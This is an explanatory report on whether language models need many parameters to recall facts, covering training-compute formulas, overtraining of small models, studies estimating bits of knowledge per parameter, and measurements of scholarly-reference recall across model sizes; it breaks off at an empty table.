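# Whether language models need to be large to know many things and follow instructions

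## What scale means, and how small and large models are compared

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The model's parameters are the numbers that govern this calculation. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterward. The smallest models in common use have a few hundred million parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. For years developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger, and people came to treat size as a measure of capability. Size is no longer a reliable measure. Some models with about three billion parameters now match models ten times their size on programming tests, but small models still trail far behind on obscure facts. Whether a model needs to be large therefore depends on whether it must recall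 facts, handle many kinds of task or follow instructions.

AI forecasters care whether capable models need to be large because larger models cost more. A small model can run on a laptop or a phone, and anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it, while a model with a trillion parameters needs a rack of specialised chips. If small models can do most of what people want, capable AI will become cheap and many organisations will build and run it. If that takes large models, the firms that own data centres will have much more say over who gets access.

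### Inside a language model

Models process text as tokens, which are common sequences of characters, such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). English text has roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each token in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after every batch to make the correct tokens more probable. Researchers measure the prediction error as the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the correct tokens. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It usually includes instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Many developers also train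 their models to write out their working, called thinking, before they answer.

Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters (here 235 billion) and the number active for each token (22 billion). The amount of computation per token depends on the active count, but the memory required depends on the total, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and the computer has to keep them all in memory.

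### Four quantities called scale

People use "scale" to mean four things: the number of parameters (N), which is what "size" normally means; the amount of training text, measured in tokens (D); training compute (C), which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run; and the compute a finished model uses for each answer.

The parameter count and the amount of text together fix the training compute, at least roughly. To process one token, a dense model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, or 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this reasoning to arrive at 6N operations per training token, and so for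 the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, according to a table of open models in DatologyAI's *UberWeb* (2026). The formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^23 operations for its training. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3 is 58 times larger, but the two training runs involved nearly the same amount of arithmetic because Granite was trained on 50 times as much text.

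| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 5,000 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
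| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1,300 per active parameter | 1.3 × 10^24 |

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, which is why Qwen3-8B took more training compute than Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee with fifty times as many total parameters. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the passage. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens does not represent exactly the same amount of text for every model.

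The same count gives the compute per answer. A trained model skips the backward step and performs about 2N operations on each token it reads or writes. Thinking adds tokens, so a dense model with 3 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of thinking does as much arithmetic as one with 30 billion parameters that writes 1,000. The Qwen3 developers found that their models' results improved steadily with more thinking. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers more than once and so does more arithmetic per token with the same parameters.

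### Training small models far past the usual amount of text

Early researchers on scale asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and they advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. In practice this meant about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for their own model, Chinchilla.

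Developers of small models now go far beyond that ratio. Alibaba trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026). According to its *Granite 4.0 Nano* announcement, IBM trained a 350-million-parameter model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 40,000 tokens per parameter.

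A model is trained once but used for years, so Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the compute spent on use to the calculation of the best model size. If a model with N parameters is trained on D tokens and processes T tokens for users over its lifetime, the total compute is 6ND + 2NT. For a given D and T, a smaller N lowers both terms. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17% of the total compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered models that make several attempts at each problem. A small model can make more attempts with the same compute, which pushed the best choice still further towards small models with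 very long training. They tested this prediction by training such models, though all of theirs had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were easy.

How far can text stand in for parameters? The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs gives an idea:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the loss. The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for limited training text. For a small model with 3 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.244 and 0.084, and the loss is 2.018. For GPT-3, they are 0.061 and 0.251, and the loss is 2.002. The totals are almost equal, but most of the small model's penalty comes from its size, while most of GPT-3's comes from its shortage of text. More text would shrink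 only the last term, so under this formula the small model's loss could never fall below 1.934, while the loss of a model of GPT-3's size could approach 1.751.

These numbers probably overstate how well the small model does. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with up to about 100 tokens per parameter. When Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000, the loss kept falling without leveling off, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. Only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000, and the others stopped at 1,000 or earlier. The supply of useful text also limits how high the ratio can go. More fundamentally, the loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with rare facts or hard reasoning, so two models with the same loss can be good at different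 things.

### Small, mid-sized and large

A small model has under 10 billion parameters in total, a mid-sized model has 10 to 100 billion, and a large model has more than 100 billion. These boundaries are conventional, and usage varies. For example, *LARK* (2026), a study of models that prove that programs for graphics chips are correct, counts a model with 40 billion active parameters among its small ones.

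The bands matter in practice partly because larger models need more memory. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card, while one with 100 billion takes up 200 gigabytes and needs several data-centre chips. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts these figures to a quarter but may make the model worse.

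This report assigns mixture-of-experts models to size bands by their total parameter count, so Trinity Large is a large model even though it uses about as much computation as a mid-sized one. One reason is that memory use depends on the total count. Another is that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the total count to be a better predictor than the active count of how many facts such a model can recall.

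### Comparing models of different sizes

The best way to isolate the effect of parameter count is to compare models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built with the same design and trained on the same text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, point to Pythia, a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI trained on identical text in identical order. Qwen3 is a newer series, with six dense models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

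Even models in the same family can differ in more than size. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B were both trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the larger model also received nearly five times the training compute. Comparing them shows the effect of adding parameters when the amount of text is fixed, but not how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Developers may also train a family's small models on the outputs of its large ones, a method called distillation, in which case part of the small models' ability comes from a large model.

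The problem is much greater when comparing models from different families. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which compares its own small model with others, notes that public models differ in "data, tokenizer, architecture, optimization, and hardware". Data quality alone can outweigh a large difference in quantity. DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion carefully selected tokens, scored 46%, 63% and 62% on three Spanish tests. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, trained on 9 trillion tokens, scored 47%, 56% and 56%. The small difference in size can hardly explain the results in *LARK*, where two models from different developers, with 16 and 18 billion active parameters, proved 25% and 54% of the easier programs correct.

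Training recipes also improve over time, and new small models are often compared with older large ones. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports that its 3-billion-parameter model beats Qwen3-32B on most of its tests, including programming and tool use. This shows that 3 billion parameters are enough for those scores, but not how much a larger model would gain from the same recipe, because nobody has trained a 32-billion-parameter model with it. Test scores can also mislead because some developers mix instructions and answers into the pre-training text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, includes an experiment on how much this inflates benchmark scores.

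Most of the evidence on size comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely disclose their sizes, which is why LARK's graph of results against size leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Outsiders estimate the sizes of closed models from prices, speed or knowledge, but the margins of error are wide, so many of the strongest models can't be placed reliably on a graph of ability against size.

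Such graphs usually have a logarithmic size axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1 billion to 10 billion takes up as much room as 100 billion to 1 trillion. A straight line on this axis means that each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points to the score. If a tenfold increase adds 15 points, a doubling adds about 4.5, whatever the starting size. Equal gains therefore require more and more additional parameters. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion adds 15 points with 9 billion more parameters, while going from 100 billion to 1 trillion takes 900 billion more to add the same 15. The line has to bend before the score reaches 100%.

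Li fitted a line of this kind to 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, using their accuracy on factual questions. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.91 (a value of 1 would put every model exactly on the line). But estimating a single model's size from its score has a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

A sudden jump on such a graph also needs careful interpretation, because the scoring rule can produce one. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, scores 11%. Raising the per-token accuracy by an eighth, to 90%, roughly triples the score to 35%.

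## How many facts a parameter can hold

A model has to store facts such as people's birthdays one at a time, because they can't be worked out from a rule the way sums can. Information theory measures the space each fact takes in bits. Picking out one of K equally likely answers takes log2 K bits, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 8.2 bits for one of 300 universities. A model that stores each parameter in 16 bits therefore can't hold more than 16 bits of facts per parameter, however it is trained. This limit is the main reason to expect that knowledgeable models must be large. How much it matters depends on how much of that memory ordinary training can fill, which several groups have measured.

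### Invented people and a ceiling of two bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program randomly picked each person's name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. No detail helped to predict another, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. Each person's details come to 47.6 bits, including 16 for the birth date, and the name adds a few more. The program then wrote each biography in English, choosing from about 50 sentence templates for each detail.

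To count what a model has learned, the researchers looked at the probability p that it gives to the correct value:

bits learned = log2 K − log2(1/p).

A model that guesses evenly among 300 universities gives the right one a probability of 1/300 and scores 0 bits. A model that gives the right one a probability of 1 scores the full 8.2 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half scores 7.2. The count includes names and details but not the filler words around them. The capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is the total over all the people divided by the number of parameters. A model with 100 million parameters that has learned 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2.

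Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. If a set of biographies required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the model learned nearly all of it. Deep and shallow models gave the same result, as did the Llama and Mistral designs. After some further training on questions and answers, the models could also use the stored facts to answer new questions about people's birthdays.

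A model can store less knowledge per parameter when each fact appears less often in training. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass over the web may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States and only a few to the birthplace of a minor poet. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

The number of facts a parameter can hold also depends on its storage format. Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 lost almost nothing, so these models still held about 2 bits of facts in each 8-bit parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut that to 0.7. Three gigabytes of memory can hold 3 billion parameters at 8 bits or 6 billion at 4 bits, and by these figures the first model stores 6 billion bits of facts and the second only 4.2 billion.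 The loss may be smaller if developers account for the rounding during training, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not try. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar loss in ordinary small models: after heavy rounding, they still wrote rare words but could no longer define them.

The number of facts a mixture-of-experts model can hold depends on its total parameter count. A model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than a dense model's.

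Low-quality text reduced capacity the most. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about them, but their capacity for the useful eighth fell by a factor of 20, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Tripling the exposures reduced the loss to a factor of three. Filler that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity. Marking every useful biography with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

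### Random strings and a figure of 3.6 bits

Real text mixes facts with patterns, which makes it hard to tell what a model has memorised. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" correctly may never have seen the sum. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from generalisation with a test based on compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text with the model's help. A text to which the model gives probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. The test compares the model under study with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, and counts as memorised only the bits that the studied model saves beyond the reference. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 30 with the studied model's help, the studied model has memorised 70 bits of it. Whatever the reference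 model can predict equally well counts as generalisation.

The team measured capacity by training models on random strings, which left nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The models memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 strings. The average over all models was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%. The team's overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter, which is unchanged in *How much can language models memorize?*, the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

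The study covered hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but those trained on random strings had at most about 20 million. Morris and colleagues used the larger models to check their capacity estimate indirectly. They used the estimate to predict how reliably a simple test could detect whether a passage had been in the training set. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 for three sizes of training set and observed 55, 71 and 96.

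On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised individual passages less and performed better on new text. The team suggests that a full model has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

### Why the estimates disagree

No experiment has isolated why one team found 2 bits per parameter and the other 3.6, but the set-ups differ in at least two ways that probably matter. First, every token in a random string counts towards the total, while a model trained on biographies also uses capacity to learn sentence forms, which aren't counted. Second, training length differs. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so with a training set about as large as the 6.9-million-parameter model could hold, each string came up more than 50,000 times, compared with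 1,000 exposures for each biographical fact.

Later measurements widened the range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method of Morris and colleagues with its own models and training settings and found 0.78 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter using random strings of zeros and ones, some of which appeared far more often than others, as facts do in real text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

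In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier researchers had trained too briefly and tuned too little, and that models may hold far more than their estimates suggest. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could learn them all. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

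Whether this gets around the ceiling depends on which parameters one counts. Each entity in these experiments had its own token, and so its own row in the table that turns tokens into numbers. With 49,920 facts, the layers of the network needed only 4,617 parameters, and the table held 99% of the model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all the larger sets, with signs of levelling off. An ordinary language model builds names from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so its table can't grow with every new entity. The study did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds in that case.

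| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographical facts, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | at least 2 |
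| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

The constant is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, and it depends heavily on training. It is much more certain that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Within each set-up, a model with ten times the parameters holds about ten times as much. Better training can raise the constant, but a parameter stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, which is eight times the figure of 2.

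### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a small model with 3 billion parameters holds 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters holds 250 gigabytes. Turning this into a number of facts requires a guess at the size of a fact. A birth date takes 16 bits once it is clear whose it is, and a longer answer about an obscure subject takes more. An illustrative 50 bits per fact, about as much as all the details of one invented person, gives these limits:

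| Bits per parameter | Facts in 3 billion parameters | Facts in 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (4-bit storage) | 42 million | 14 billion |
| 1 (100 exposures) | 60 million | 20 billion |
| 2 (1,000 exposures) | 120 million | 40 billion |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 216 million | 72 billion |

An earlier estimate used real facts. For *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters on entries from a table of 10 million companies, and later on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts at the time. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly, and found that capacity grew linearly with model size. By extending this trend, they calculated that memorising all of Wikidata would take a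 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data, which they called "almost implausible" for ordinary training.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Models with more than a trillion parameters exist, and the figure depended on stopping at 100 passes, although the team's tests showed that capacity kept growing until about 1,000. At 50 bits per fact, the team's line gives 0.75 bits per parameter, close to the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, Wikidata would fit into 375 billion parameters. The team's finding that models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes holds up better.

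### Packing more facts into the same memory

What happens when the facts exceed the ceiling? A model might keep some facts exactly and lose the rest, or keep all of them in a blurred form. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out the best result that any learner could achieve, using a branch of information theory called rate-distortion theory. Suppose a learner has seen M unrelated facts, each with K possible answers, and has B bits in which to store the answers. If it spreads its memory over all of them, the lowest error rate D it can reach on facts it has seen satisfies

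B/M = log2 K − h(D) − D log2(K − 1),

where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D). The left side is the memory available per fact. The first term on the right is the cost of storing an answer perfectly, and the other two are the savings from tolerating mistakes. Once B/M reaches log2 K, the error can be zero. Below that, some errors are unavoidable even on facts that were in the training text.

With ten possible answers, storing a fact without error takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. The lowest possible error rate is 1.1% at 50 facts, 27.5% at 100, 65.3% at 500 and 78.7% at 2,000, compared with 90% for guessing.

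A learner can still get more answers right by blurring all the facts than by storing some exactly. With 500 facts and 160 bits, a learner that stores 48 facts exactly and guesses the rest gets about 93 right. One that stores all 500 imprecisely can get about 173 right, but no single answer is dependable.

The error over all possible questions can meanwhile move in the other direction. If there are Q possible questions and the learner has seen the answers to M of them, its total error is at least

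(M/Q) × D + (1 − M/Q) × (1 − 1/K).

The second term is the error from guessing on facts the model has never seen. With Q = 5,000 and the same 160 bits, going from 50 facts seen to 2,000 lowers the best possible total error slightly, from 89.1% to 85.5%, but raises the error on seen facts from 1.1% to 78.7%. A model can therefore score better overall while recalling any particular fact it has seen much less reliably.

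Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. They invented names, assigned each a random digit, and taught the model the pairs through adapters of three sizes, given by their rank. The table shows the model's error on the pairs it was taught.

| Pairs taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
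| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rise with the number of facts, and the rise starts later with a larger adapter, as the theory predicts. But the adapters were almost certainly not full. By a rough count, the smallest has about 3 million parameters, and 28,672 random digits contain only 95,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per parameter. Even with a generous allowance for recognising the names, the total is well below 2 bits per parameter. Each pair appeared only about 20 times in training, so the limit was more likely how much the adapters could learn in that time. Wang and colleagues treat rank as a stand-in for usable memory and do not equate it with the B in their formula.

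Related facts need less capacity than unrelated ones, because a learner can store one and derive others from it. In the same study, the error was 44.7% on 8,192 questions with independent answers, but 9.1% on 8,192 questions whose answers followed from 820 underlying facts. Models do not always store related facts this efficiently. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues found that two-way relations did take less capacity, but only after they had tuned the training settings thoroughly.

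### Why a 7-billion-parameter model does not hold Wikipedia

Storing facts requires a larger model only when the facts exceed a smaller model's capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold up to 14 billion bits, which is probably enough for English Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia has 4.5 billion words and all English textbooks have at most 16 billion. They believe that the two together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they did not measure this. As a rough check, one of their sample biographies contains 47.6 bits in 54 words. At that density, Wikipedia would contain about 4 billion bits, and Wikipedia and the textbooks together about 18 billion. Encyclopedia articles may well be denser, but Wikipedia alone would fit even at three times that density.

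Real models of this size still get many of Wikipedia's facts wrong, partly because those facts appear too rarely in the training data. At 1.4 tokens per word, Wikipedia has about 6.3 billion tokens. Showing a model every fact in it 1,000 times would take 6.3 trillion tokens, or 42% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3 8B. Famous facts reach 1,000 exposures anyway because thousands of other pages repeat them. An obscure fact may appear only in one article and a handful of copies, far below even the 100 exposures that gave 1 bit per parameter.

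The rest of the training text further reduces how many facts a parameter can hold. In the low-quality-text experiment, capacity fell by a factor of 20 when an eighth of the text was useful, and a single pass over Wikipedia would be only 0.04% of a 15-trillion-token run. Web text is less harmful than the filler in that experiment, since much of it repeats common knowledge, and repetitive filler did no harm. But it also contains huge numbers of product codes, addresses and other one-off details. Lu and colleagues also found that facts learned later overwrite earlier ones, which does the most harm when the earlier ones do not come up again.

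The parameters that store encyclopedic facts also have to hold grammar, programming languages, other human languages and everything else that lowers the prediction error. Training rewards a correct prediction equally whether the token belongs to a date of birth or a cookie notice, so what the parameters store depends on what is most common in the training text.

More parameters help with rare facts even when a small model has spare capacity, because larger models memorise faster. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a random string. When the team replaced all the strings partway through training, the models learned the new ones faster than the first set. The largest single-layer models, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after one presentation. The models were tiny and the strings meaningless, so the numbers do not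 carry over to Wikipedia. If the effect does carry over, a large model will know more obscure facts than a small one trained on the same text, even if the small one could have held them all.

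## Factual recall measured across model sizes

In controlled experiments, larger models hold more facts and need to see each one fewer times to memorise it. If ordinary models behave the same way, large ones should answer more factual questions correctly than small ones, and the gap should be widest on obscure facts.

Two early studies suggested that factual recall depends on both model size and how often a fact appears in the training data. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, trained Google's T5 models to answer trivia questions without looking anything up. Accuracy rose with size, from 220 million parameters to 11 billion. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rose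 strongly with the count. Larger models also did better on rare facts, but the improvement was so gradual that the team expected good accuracy on them to require models many orders of magnitude larger. Neither team combined size and frequency in a single formula.

### A formula for size and rarity

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured factual recall by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references from memory on each of 24 topics. References are convenient for this test because each contains several facts (title, authors, year, journal) that a program can look up. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly works, lists 8.6 million works on the most common topic, energy, and 32 on the rarest, school dropout prevention in rural areas.

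A checking service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared it with the closest match, field by field. Each field earned one point if it matched, zero if it could not be confirmed, and minus one if it contradicted the record. Titles and identifiers counted most. The team multiplied the weighted result by a score for relevance to the topic to give each reference a quality score from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so his co-authors checked its accuracy without him. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers in 94.4% of cases, and every mismatch involved a real paper that the service had failed to confirm.

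The team then fitted a formula to the results of 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is S-shaped, almost flat near 0, steepest at 0.5 and almost flat again near 1. The formula gives these predictions for three of the topics:

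| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

By these coefficients, a model needs roughly twice the parameters to do as well on a topic that is ten times rarer. Dividing S by ten lowers the sum inside the brackets by 0.46. To restore it, log10 P has to rise by 0.46/1.48 = 0.31, which means multiplying the parameters by 10^0.31, or about 2. Rural school dropout prevention is 38,000 times rarer than climate change, so by the same calculation a model needs about 27 times the parameters to do as well on it.

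Even very large models still don't score high on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from dense models with at most 405 billion parameters.

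The doubling rule applies to topics, and recalling single facts probably requires a larger increase in model size. A topic with ten times as many papers also has more facts, so each fact does not come up ten times as often. The citation counts of correctly recalled papers give a rough estimate of the difference, since a much-cited paper appears in many reference lists. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the basic version of Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the median only by a factor of about 2.2. This probably understates how much the large models can recall, because the models selected which papers to list and tend to list famous ones first.

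### How well the formula fits

The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores across 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Averaging each model's scores over all topics removes much of the scatter, and size alone then explains 79% of the variation between the 16 models. Within single model families, size explains 74% to 94%, though each family has only three to six models.

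Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.05, although they are the same size and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice as much text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion total parameters, scored 0.14, less than half of Llama's score. What a developer puts in the training text, and how often, can evidently matter more than a tenfold difference in size.

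The other 22 of the 38 entries were mixture-of-experts models, closed models of unknown size and versions of the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. When Smith and colleagues plotted 28 models of known size by their total parameters, size still explained 71% of the differences in average score. This agrees with the experiments on invented biographies, where a mixture-of-experts model's capacity depended on its total parameter count. Scores rose with topic frequency in all 38 models except Grok 3, which showed almost no relation. The relation was also very weak in DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably because that model scored well on nearly every topic.

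Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by how a model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in a space with N dimensions. A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so retrieving one concept also picks up some noise from the others. A concept's signal is stronger the more often it appears in training, and the model recalls the concept if the signal rises above the noise. More parameters lower the noise. Recall therefore depends on the ratio of signal to noise, and the logarithm of that ratio is a sum like the one in the formula. They offer this as a motivation for the formula, not a proof, and their data fit the explanation but do not rule out others.

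The study was limited to English topics and references, and the team could not see what text the models had trained on. Scholarly references may also be unusually common in training text, so the coefficients could be quite different for other kinds of fact.

### From invented references to real ones

Models at the bottom of the curve, which the team calls the floor, produced text that looked like references but reflected little knowledge of real publications. SourceVerify could confirm 22 of the 215 references Llama 3.2 1B wrote. Eight of that model's nine political science references cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3-8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

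On the steep part of the curve, called the ramp, models mix correct references with partly wrong ones, such as a real paper with the wrong year or a missing co-author. The proportions change gradually with model size. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 63% from the 70-billion-parameter model and 72% from the 405-billion-parameter model. The share it could not confirm at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%.

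Extra size improves scores less near the top of the range, because a model there already knows most of what the questions ask. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, so the other three had probably not reached the highest score that size can bring. If a test is made up mostly of common facts, the average scores of large models will level off even while the models are still improving on rare facts.

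### Facts that small models know

Small models recall the most common facts almost as well as large ones. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models from four families on six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Hungary is", and checked how it continued.

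| Family | Smallest model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
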